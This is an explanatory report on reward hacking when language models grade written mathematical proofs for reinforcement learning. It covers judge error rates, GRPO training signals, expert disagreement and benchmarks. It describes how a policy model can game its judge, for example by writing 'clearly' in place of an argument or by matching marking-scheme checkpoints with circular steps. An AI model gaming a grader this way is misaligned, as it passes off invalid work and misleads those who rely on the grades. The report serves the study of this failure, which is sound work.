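# Reward hacking when language models grade written proofs

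## How a language model grades a proof and how its grade trains another model

Language models can write mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, and other language models can grade them. To train a model with these grades, developers have it write many proofs and have a grading model mark each one. The training procedure then makes proofs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward instead of from examples to copy. The grading model sometimes passes wrong proofs and fails correct ones. Because the training procedure uses only the grade, it reinforces wrong proofs too when they earn high grades.

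Papers call the grading model a grader, verifier, evaluator or judge. This report uses "judge" for all of them. The model being trained is the policy, the standard term in reinforcement learning for the system whose behaviour the reward shapes.

### Why checking the final answer is not enough

Developers can do without a judge when problems have numerical answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on such problems. The model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a simple program compared it with the known answer. During training, accuracy on the AIME, an American contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues chose not to use learned reward models for this work because they had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that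 the model being trained raises its reward with outputs that lack the quality the reward is meant to measure.

Proofs don't fit this method, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each obstacle. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that, for fixed positive integers k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d for every large enough odd n. A solution has no final answer to put in a box, because the problem already states the conclusion.

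The other example, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, does have an answer. The task is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is constant once n is large enough. The only such pair is a = b = 1. A solver can guess this by trying small numbers, without knowing why every other pair fails, and an answer checker would give the guess full reward.

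*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to produce correct final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often call incorrect proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

Human experts could grade the proofs, but not as fast as training requires. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small proof-writing model on batches of 64 problems with 16 proofs each, so every batch needed 1,024 grades. Formal proof languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks each step, remove the need for a judge, but the proof has to be written in that language. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) argues that most proofs will still need grading in natural language until formal checking covers the breadth of research mathematics.

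### What the judge receives and returns

A judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a long prompt. The prompt always contains the problem and the proof. It may also contain a reference solution, which is a known correct proof for comparison, and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points on that problem and the faults that lose them. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge given both aids with a judge given neither. Grading with neither is called blind grading.

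Developers have given the judge different materials when training policies. Qu and colleagues gave their judge a marking scheme but no reference solution. Shao and colleagues gave theirs neither, only general instructions about what separates a rigorous proof from a flawed one. They reason that people can find faults in a proof without having a correct one to compare it with, and that an open problem has no known correct proof.

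The marking schemes that Ma and colleagues use have three parts: checkpoints that add up to 7 points, a list of remarks that earn nothing, and deductions for typical faults. For a USAMO problem about the roots of a polynomial, one checkpoint gives 2 points for a particular counting argument, and a deduction limits any proof that stops there to 3 out of 7. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from the official solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. A bad scheme can distort the grade of every proof of its problem, so the remaining 15% could do more damage than scattered errors in grading individual proofs.

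The judge model returns a grade, usually with reasons. The judge in Ma and colleagues' study returns a whole number from 0 to 7, an explanation of how the points add up, and a list of specific errors. Shao and colleagues' judge summarises the faults, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The simplest judges return only pass or fail.

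A points scale takes more effort to set up, but it lets the judge rank proofs that a pass/fail verdict would lump together. Ma and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's o3 model write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and asking different judges to pick the best proof for each problem. Human experts gave the pass/fail judge's picks an average of 2.48 out of 7. The best points judge's picks averaged 4.14, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. Some of the points judge's lead probably came from having a reference solution and a marking scheme, and from taking the median of five gradings.

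### A small example

Olympiad problems are too long to carry around, so here is a problem that shows the same machinery at work.

> Prove that 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n² for every positive integer n.

The reference solution uses induction, which proves the claim for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. For n = 1, both sides equal 1. Suppose the claim holds for some k, so that 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k². Adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, to both sides gives k² + 2k + 1 on the right, which is (k + 1)². So the claim holds for k + 1, and therefore for every n.

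The marking scheme follows that solution:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Base case: checks n = 1 | 1 |
| Induction hypothesis: assumes the claim for some k | 2 |
| Inductive step: derives the claim for k + 1 | 4 |

Suppose a policy writes, "For n = 1 both sides are 1. Assume the sum of the first k odd numbers is k². Then the claim clearly holds for k + 1, and we are done." This earns 1 + 2 = 3 points. The conclusion is true and the proof is laid out like a proper induction, but it gives no argument for the inductive step, the only step that needed one. A weaker attempt might check n = 1 to 5, claim that the pattern continues, and earn 1 point.

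If the question were instead "find a formula for the sum", that weaker attempt would reach n², and an answer checker would give it the same reward as the complete proof.

### Two kinds of error

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes an invalid proof, and a false rejection when it fails a valid one. On a points scale, these terms apply only after someone has chosen a cut-off. If only 7 counts as a pass, a judge that gives the "clearly" proof above a 7 makes a false acceptance. A judge that gives it a 5 has not accepted it, but the score is still too high, and that affects training.

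Two rates describe a judge's accuracy: the true positive rate, which is the share of valid proofs it accepts, and the true negative rate, which is the share of invalid proofs it rejects. Subtracting either rate from 100% gives the corresponding error rate, so a judge with a true positive rate of 90% wrongly rejects 10% of valid proofs. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge that accepts every proof has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero. Measured rates vary considerably between judges.

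Many of the proofs a judge accepts can be invalid even when its error rates are low. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid proofs and rejects 90% of invalid ones, and a policy writes 100 proofs, 20 of them valid. On average the judge accepts 18 valid proofs and 8 invalid ones, so nearly a third of the proofs it accepts are invalid. On a harder problem, where only 2 of the 100 proofs are valid, it accepts about 2 valid proofs and 10 invalid ones. The judge's error rates are the same, but more than four-fifths of the proofs it rewards are now invalid.

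### From a grade to a training signal

Guo, Shao, Qu and their colleagues all trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same problem. The policy writes a group of proofs for one problem and the judge grades each of them. For each proof the method then computes an advantage, which is the proof's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

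> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of proof number i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. Training makes the text of a proof more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, but limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Suppose the policy writes four proofs of the odd-number problem. Proof A is complete, and B, C and D all skip the inductive step. The table compares the correct grades with those from a judge whose only mistake is giving B full marks.

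| Proof | Correct grade | Advantage | Grade with one mistake | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (complete) | 7 | +1.73 | 7 | +1.00 |
| B (skips the step) | 3 | −0.58 | 7 | +1.00 |
| C (skips the step) | 3 | −0.58 | 3 | −1.00 |
| D (skips the step) | 3 | −0.58 | 3 | −1.00 |

One wrong grade changes all four advantages. Training now encourages B as strongly as A, and it encourages A about two-fifths less than it would with the correct grade. C and D have the same gap as B, but training discourages them more than it should. The advantage applies equally to every word of a proof, so training encourages the phrase that hides B's gap as much as B's correct base case.

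Because the formula compares proofs only within a group, some errors cancel. A judge that adds a point to every proof also raises the mean by a point, so the advantages don't change. Qu and colleagues therefore ignored overall severity when they chose a judge. They looked only at how far it placed each proof above or below the average for that problem, and compared this with grades from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure, adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made their judge slightly worse (an average error of 1.26 against 1.19), so they left the solution out. The comparison shows agreement between two judges, and only indirectly agreement with mathematicians.

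When every proof in a group gets the same grade, no grade differs from the mean and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement within the group and prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, it determines the size of the training update. Identical grades are common when problems are too hard. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, calculates that a model with a success rate of 0.08% will fail all eight attempts in a group 99.4% of the time. Qu and colleagues removed problems that their starting model never solved and those it solved at least 70% of the time. They chose 16 proofs per problem partly because only 2–3% of problems then produced no success.

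False acceptances distort training more on hard problems. If all 16 proofs in a group are invalid and the judge fails them all, the group has no effect on training. If the judge passes one by mistake, with a pass worth 1 and a fail worth 0, the formula gives that proof an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. In a group where half the proofs pass, each passing proof gets an advantage of 1.

Part of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the division gives extra weight to problems where nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. The lone false acceptance would then get 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for a passing proof in the evenly split group, but by a much smaller margin.

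The harm from a judge's errors also depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose the errors are random, regardless of the proof's content. A valid proof then receives an average reward equal to the judge's true positive rate (TPR), and an invalid one receives 1 − TNR, where TNR is the true negative rate. If both rates are 90%, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. Valid proofs receive more reward on average whenever TPR and TNR add up to more than 100%, so training still favors valid proofs, but with more noise.

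Hou tested the case of equal rates on grade-school word problems, with a one-billion-parameter model and a program that checked final answers. The untrained model solved 18.3% of the test problems, and after training with a correct checker it solved 44.4%. When 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the noise made little difference. Hou then replaced the checker with one that looked only at whether the answer had the required format. The model learned to use the format 97% of the time but solved only 26.0% and 22.5% of the problems. The runs were short, the model was small, and the problems did not involve proofs, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But the contrast is large enough that random errors probably do less harm in general than a checker that ignores correctness.

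A model that grades proofs can make random or systematic mistakes. If it misses a gap one time in ten, at random, the model being trained gains nothing by leaving the step out. But if it misses the gap whenever the proof says "clearly", adding that word gets an incomplete proof rewarded, and the model being trained can learn to add it.

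## What counts as a correct written proof

Calling a judge's verdict a false acceptance requires knowing that the proof was invalid. In practice this knowledge comes from human experts who read and label proofs. Experts agree about most proofs but not all, partly because they miss errors and partly because "correct" can mean several things.

### Truth, validity, detail and exposition

A proof can have some of these qualities and lack others: a true conclusion, a valid chain of inference, enough detail for its intended reader, and good exposition. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gives some short examples. Eight research mathematicians read arguments for the claim that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Weber told them that students had written the arguments.

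It is true that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is, but one of the arguments starts by writing n as 3m. This assumes that n is divisible by 3, which is what the student had to prove. From there the student can show only the converse, that n² is divisible by 3 whenever n is. All the mathematicians rejected the argument.

A proof is valid if each step follows from the problem's assumptions, earlier steps or established results, and the last step is the claim itself. This guarantees that the claim is true, but reaching a true conclusion is weak evidence that the proof is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had experts check the proofs that came with correct final answers. The models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer about equally often, but also requiring a valid proof lowered o3's accuracy by almost 30% and Gemini's by only 8%.

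Another argument in Weber's study is harder to classify. It starts from n² = 3x, rewrites this as n · n = 3x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The step is correct because a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but the argument leaves out this reason. The omission matters because the same wording with 4 in place of 3 would lead to the false conclusion that n is divisible by 4 whenever n² is. For example, 6² = 36 is divisible by 4, but 6 is not.

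All eight mathematicians noticed the theorem that would justify the step. Five still called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one couldn't decide. They struggled to judge it because they didn't know whether the students could take the theorem for granted. One reasoned that the course couldn't have covered the theorem yet, because the exercise would be silly if it had.

A gap in a proof is a step whose justification the writer leaves to the reader. All ordinary proofs have gaps because strict formal derivations would be impractically long, as Inglis and Alcock point out in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. The less a proof leaves to the reader, the more rigorous it is, and a standard of rigour sets how large the gaps may be.

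That standard depends on who is writing and for whom. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians shortened proofs of three propositions. One proposition was that some run of 100 consecutive integers contains no primes. The proof uses the numbers 101! + j for j from 2 to 101, where 101! is the product of the integers from 1 to 101. None of these numbers is prime, because j divides both 101! and j.

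All nine could follow the shortened proofs. Most accepted them as a colleague's lecture material but were more critical when told a student had written the same text. One would have accepted the shortened proof about primes from a student in a real analysis course, but found it less convincing from a student just learning to write proofs.

How well a proof is written is a separate question from whether it is valid. One of the arguments in Weber's study is a valid proof by contradiction with a clumsy opening. Seven mathematicians accepted it, and one rejected it because of the first three lines. Conversely, the "clearly" proof of the odd-number formula is tidily laid out as an induction but has no inductive step. *What constitutes a well written proof* reports interviews with four mathematicians, who agreed that correct logic and clarity matter most but differed in how much attention they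 paid to layout, grammar and notation.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

A proof can contain an error without failing. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fatal errors, which invalidate the overall argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, which a minor correction or extra justification would repair.

Suppose two proofs that the first n odd numbers add up to n² both check n = 1, assume the formula for n = k, and then wrongly call the next odd number 2k − 1. One proof then adds the correct number, 2k + 1, and gets (k + 1)². Changing one sign repairs it. The other gets (k + 1)² by substituting k + 1 into the formula it is supposed to prove. This is circular, and a repair would have to supply the whole inductive step.

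The first error is the same in both proofs, so an annotator who marks only that error gives them the same label. If that label counts as a failure, the sound proof fails because of a typo. If someone dismisses the typo as harmless, the circular proof passes, because nobody recorded its real fault. Kong and colleagues say that proofs written by language models often contain minor slips before the more serious failure. They therefore had experts read each of 888 proofs to the end, note the recoverable errors, locate the first fatal one and suggest corrections.

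The boundary between the two kinds of error is not sharp. Weber's argument about n · n = 3x needs only one more sentence, and a mathematician who rejected it said it could be salvaged. The repair is minor in length, but it supplies the only idea the problem required.

Almost any failed proof of a true statement can become valid with enough rewriting. Kong and colleagues had models revise faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, and this produced about 1,200 proofs that passed a check by stronger models. How much mathematics a repair would have to add is therefore a better test of a proof than whether someone could repair it.

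A points scale can record the difference. For the polynomial problem mentioned earlier, the marking scheme that Ma and colleagues used takes off one point for a minor gap, but allows at most 5 out of 7 if the proof of the central lemma is flawed.

### How far expert graders agree

Ospanov and colleagues quote an agreement rate of about 90.4% for mathematics competitions with pass-or-fail grading. The figure almost certainly comes from the Open Proof Corpus, where it covers only a sample of proofs written by language models, mostly for competition problems. The corpus contains 5,062 such proofs, marked by 13 graders who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection in their countries. About a tenth of the proofs each went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

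Dekoninck and colleagues use this to estimate how often a single grader is wrong. On a pass-or-fail scale, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, then

> 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p ≈ 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A subtle flaw that escapes one expert is more likely than usual to escape another, and the formula then counts their shared mistake as agreement.

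Graders seem to agree less on a 0–7 scale. In ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' dataset of 435 graded solutions, 41% of the solutions had more than one grader, and 87.5% of the grades were within one point of each other. The graders had already settled how to handle edge cases in a calibration phase. In Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues' dataset, two annotators graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Their grades were identical for 58% of the solutions, within one point for 85%, and within two points for 94%.

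These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. If two graders give every proof either 0 or 1, they will always be within one point of each other, even if they guess. Ospanov and colleagues therefore also report quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the graders' disagreement with what chance would produce:

> κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of proofs that received i points from one grader and j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each grader kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. The weight wᵢⱼ increases with the size of the disagreement, from 1/49 for a one-point difference to 1 for a seven-point difference. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

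Here are two made-up pairs of graders, each marking four proofs:

| | Grader A | Grader B | Same grade | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades spread out | 0, 0, 7, 7 | 0, 1, 6, 7 | 50% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Grades bunched together | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% | 0 |

Both pairs differ by one point on two of the four proofs. The graders clearly agree about which proofs are good when the grades are spread out, but when the grades are bunched together, knowing A's grade for a proof doesn't help predict B's.

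The Trojan-Bench annotators had a kappa of 0.76, which means the squared differences between their scores added up to 24% of what chance would produce. Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable kappa for automated scoring in education.

Kappa also allows a rough comparison with the Open Proof Corpus, where about 43% of the proofs are correct. If the proofs with two graders had the same mix, chance alone would give 51% agreement, and the observed 90.4% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.8. Agreement in the two datasets is therefore much closer when measured by kappa than by raw percentages (90.4% and 58%). Most of the difference between those percentages probably comes from having eight possible grades instead of two.

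### Oversight or different standards

Experts may disagree about a proof because one of them missed an error, or because they all saw the same thing and disagree about whether it matters. Inglis and Alcock raise both possibilities after watching 12 mathematicians read six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, but split six to six on a proof involving exponentials and logarithms. One objected that it was unclear which definitions the proof used. Another thought the proof was probably valid, but with "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

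In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When those who accepted it saw an objection that other mathematicians had raised, they usually kept their original view. This is good evidence that they disagreed because their standards differ, rather than because some overlooked a problem, though only for a single argument.

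The Open Proof Corpus reports a contrasting result. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements between its graders and found that most came from errors that one of them had overlooked. The two results are compatible, because the graders of the corpus had agreed in advance on which omissions were acceptable. They wrote the guidelines together and revised them after a trial on about 300 proofs. This settled most questions of standards, so overlooked errors were the main remaining cause of disagreement.

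Weber's study shows how an expert can overlook an error. In 19 cases, a mathematician accepted a general step after looking only at examples. After checking that 3² + 1 = 10, one accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even a. The claim is true, but a false claim could have passed the same check.

Standards also seem to differ mainly in unusual cases. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Summarising the results in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. The mathematicians accepted two typical textbook proofs and rejected an argument that offered only empirical evidence, with agreement above 98% on these three.

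Most competition proofs, then, probably have a right verdict that careful experts would reach, provided they know what the writer may assume. A judge needs the same information. If its prompt doesn't describe the intended reader, a proof like the one about n · n = 3x has no single correct grade.

### Whether a judge can be better than its labels

Developers test judges, and sometimes train them, on expert labels. This suggests that a judge can't be more reliable than the experts who supplied the labels.

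Errors in the expert labels limit how well a judge can score on a test. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will match only 95% of them, and a judge can score higher only by repeating some of the experts' mistakes. A perfect judge could still score above 90.4%, the rate at which two graders agree, because that figure reflects the errors of both graders. The best judge in the Open Proof Corpus matches the labels about 90% of the time, which is about as well as a second expert would do.

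But a judge's score against the labels can differ from its reliability, and a judge trained on imperfect labels doesn't necessarily reproduce their errors. Random errors form no pattern for the judge to learn. Hou's experiment with randomly flipped verdicts showed a similar effect in training a policy. However, if experts regularly overlook the same kind of gap, a judge trained on their labels can learn to overlook it too.

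The labels can also be more accurate than any single grader. If three experts each make mistakes 5% of the time, independently, their majority vote would be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. As before, independence is an optimistic assumption, and voting doesn't catch a flaw that most of the experts miss.

Finding a definite error is better evidence than a vote. If two experts pass a proof and a third points to a step that fails for n = 6, the third is right, and the others can quickly confirm it. Kong and colleagues gained this advantage by having experts mark the fatal step instead of only recording a verdict. Ospanov and colleagues got a similar benefit by inserting known faults into correct solutions, so they didn't need a grader to discover them. The annotators still had to decide how many points to deduct for each fault.

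Discussion between graders helps because an expert who found an error can show it to one who missed it. ProofBench's graders settled their disagreements this way. When graders disagree about standards, discussion may lead them to agree on a convention, but it can't show that either side was wrong. It also can't help with errors that every grader missed, or with proofs that only one person graded, which make up 59% of ProofBench and about 90% of the Open Proof Corpus.

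A label of "invalid" can be more reliable than a label of "valid", because an expert can support it by pointing to a specific fault, while "valid" means only that nobody found one. So when a judge rejects a proof that the experts passed, someone should check the fault it reports before counting the verdict as a false rejection.

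## Why judges accept flawed proofs

Here is another attempt at the odd-number problem, set out under the headings a grader would expect:

> Base case. For n = 1, both sides equal 1.
>
> Induction hypothesis. Suppose 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) = k² for some k.
>
> Inductive step. The next odd number is 2k + 1. By the formula, 1 + 3 + … + (2k − 1) + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)² = k² + 2k + 1. So the claim holds for k + 1.
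>
> Conclusion. By induction, the claim holds for every n.

Every equation here is true, but the inductive step is circular because "by the formula" relies on the claim for k + 1.

The same wording would also "prove" a false formula, such as n² − n + 1 in place of n². The base case still works because the new formula gives the right sum for n = 1, and the claim again holds for k + 1 "by the formula". But for n = 2 the new formula gives 3, while 1 + 3 = 4.

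The original attempt earns 3 of 7 points under the marking scheme, the same as the earlier "clearly" proof. A judge that uses the scheme as a checklist could easily award all 7, because the proof has a passage for each of the scheme's three landmarks. The passage on the inductive step even contains the expressions 2k + 1, k² + 2k + 1 and (k + 1)², as the reference solution does. The reference solution gets k² + 2k + 1 from the hypothesis and factorises it, whereas the flawed proof starts from (k + 1)² and expands it. To catch the difference, a judge has to check what justifies each line as well as whether the line is true.

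### The faults that judges miss

VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, tests judges on the 888 expert-marked proofs from AdvancedMathBench. Language models wrote the proofs for problems from undergraduate and doctoral exams, textbooks and a college contest. The judges graded blind and returned a verdict with a list of errors.

To find difficult cases, Kong and colleagues had one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each candidate proof several times. They kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Judges, especially Intern-S2-Preview-35B itself, would probably do better on a random sample of proofs.

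| Judge (July 2026) | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs, but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort) accepted only 27% of the invalid proofs but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. It accepted fewer invalid proofs and rejected fewer valid ones than the older GPT-5.2, so stricter grading alone doesn't explain the improvement.

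The labels make the judges look somewhat too lenient because Kong and colleagues count a proof as invalid if it contains any error, even a recoverable one. Some of these false acceptances are therefore sound proofs with a slip in notation. But a judge also gets credit for rejecting an invalid proof even if it objects to the wrong step. When Kong and colleagues scored the judges' reasons too, giving only partial credit for incomplete matches with the experts' notes, GPT-5.5-xhigh's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

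*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) measures what share of invalid proofs a judge can reject while rejecting at most 10% of valid ones. An ordinary judge built on gpt-oss-120b rejected 54% of the invalid proofs in one set and 43% in another. On a third set, no useful setting met the limit, which counts as 0%. The paper's own method rejected between 61% and 85% with the same model.

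Kong and colleagues also sorted the invalid proofs that two of their judges accepted by the kind of fault each judge had missed:

| Fault in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 15 | 32 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
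| False mathematical statement | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Reasoning errors (logical leaps, circularity, false statements and miscalculations) and structural errors (incomplete arguments and wrong references) together account for 88% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's misses and 84% of a second model's.

The table can also be divided into proofs that lack something necessary (leaps and incomplete arguments) and proofs that contain something false (miscalculations and false statements). The first group makes up 58% of each judge's misses, and the second makes up 18%. A judge can refute a false line by calculating or finding a counterexample, but when an argument is missing, there is nothing to refute. A capable judge may also know why a step is true and not notice that the proof never explains it.

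Kong and colleagues give an example of a proof that omits a necessary step. The task is to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof uses a standard method from calculus to show that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, then concludes that the circle is shortest. The experts marked this conclusion as a fatal error because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, because every other positive integer has a square larger than itself and so cannot be the largest.

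Circular reasoning, the fault in the odd-number proof, accounts for only 3 and 6 of the misses. It also seems uncommon in model-written proofs. When the same two models wrote proofs for another part of AdvancedMathBench, it caused 4 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures and 11 of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's 177. The table therefore shows which faults judges miss most often, but not which are hardest to detect, which would require knowing how many proofs with each fault the judges had read.

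At least some of the misses are systematic, so a policy could learn to exploit them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (June 2026) tested GPT-5.4 judges on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. The judges passed invalid proofs so consistently that the paper ruled out chance variation between runs as the explanation. A more elaborate procedure that checked each step found the fatal flaw in all ten, so a language model could detect these flaws. The set is too small to give a reliable error rate.

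### How many accepted proofs are valid

False acceptances are a bigger problem at GPT-5.5-xhigh's measured rates than at the invented 90% rates in the earlier example. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 proofs and 100 of them are valid. The judge accepts about 79 of the valid proofs and about 240 (26.7%) of the 900 invalid ones. Only about a quarter of the 319 accepted proofs are valid.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

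> valid : invalid among accepted proofs = (valid : invalid among all proofs) × TPR / (1 − TNR)

For GPT-5.5-xhigh, the last factor is 0.789 / 0.267, or about 3, so acceptance by this judge roughly triples the odds that a proof is valid, whatever the odds were before. In the example, they rise from 1 to 9 to about 1 to 3. For Claude Opus 4.8, the factor is only about 1.6.

| Valid among all proofs | Valid among those GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts | Valid among those Claude Opus 4.8 accepts |
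|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 25% | 50% | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 2% | 6% | 3% |

The formula also gives the accuracy a judge would need. If 10% of all proofs are valid, then for 90% of accepted proofs to be valid, acceptance has to raise the odds of validity from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. A judge that accepts 78.9% of valid proofs would then have to reject about 99% of invalid ones.

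These figures assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, but they won't be. A weak policy writes many proofs that are obviously wrong. Ma and colleagues had experts grade proofs by two small models, and at least 70% of each model's proofs earned no points. Their best judge, which had a reference solution and a marking scheme, was off by an average of 0.43 points on the small models' proofs, compared with 0.93 on proofs by stronger models. The table is therefore probably too pessimistic for a weak policy. It becomes more realistic as the policy stops making obvious mistakes, because VerifierBench consists of plausible proofs.

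In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on 204 proofs for competition problems, most of them invalid. The judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, graded each proof five times and took the majority verdict. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the valid proofs, but only 18.3% of all the proofs it accepted were valid. With a prompt written for grading proofs, it accepted 87.1% of the valid proofs, and 57.6% of all the proofs it accepted were valid. The model was the same both times, so a published error rate applies to a model together with its prompt.

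A stronger policy writes more valid proofs, so a proof the judge accepts is more likely to be valid. *TCSAlgBench* (September 2026), a benchmark of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, accepts a proof if it passes at least two gradings. One author checked ten accepted proofs by GPT-5.5, and all ten were correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if a quarter of the accepted proofs were invalid, a random ten would all be valid about 6% of the time. The paper also cites a related benchmark, TCS-Bench, whose judge agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs, though that judge could see a reference proof.

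### Faults planted in correct solutions

VerifierBench depends on experts finding the mistakes that models happened to make. Ospanov and colleagues avoided this in Trojan-Bench, published in October 2026, by planting mistakes in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new version, they chose a target grade at random and inserted errors that would lower the solution to that grade under the marking scheme. They deducted more for errors in fundamental steps, since later steps usually depend on them.

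The resulting 48 solutions contain 71 planted faults. The largest groups are 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems and 12 conceptual errors, such as a wrong construction.

The kappa between the two annotators was 0.76. No judge reached 0.70 against the expert grades, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 when grading blind.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models and model settings as judges with both aids, and 18 gave grades that were too high on average. GPT-5's grades were 1.0 point too high, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 1.4 and Kimi-K2.5's 1.9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed most with the experts as measured by kappa, gave grades that were 0.6 points too low.

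Judges may be this generous partly because of how Ospanov and colleagues built the solutions. Each faulty solution is an edited copy of a correct one, so it still contains most of the steps in the marking scheme and closely matches the reference solution. When some judges graded the same solutions blind, they scored them too low instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from more than a point too high to about half a point too low. This fits the idea that judges give credit for steps they recognize from the marking scheme, although a blind judge also has to guess how many points each step is worth.

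Trojan-Bench covers only six problems, and its judges don't include GPT-5.5. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026), a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, closely matched human graders on handwritten student work in four areas of mathematics, with little overall tendency to grade too high or too low. But students' mistakes are probably easier to see than faults that experts have hidden in a polished solution. Training a policy is more like grading the experts' solutions, because the policy's proofs change in response to the grades.

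### Credit for the appearance of a proof

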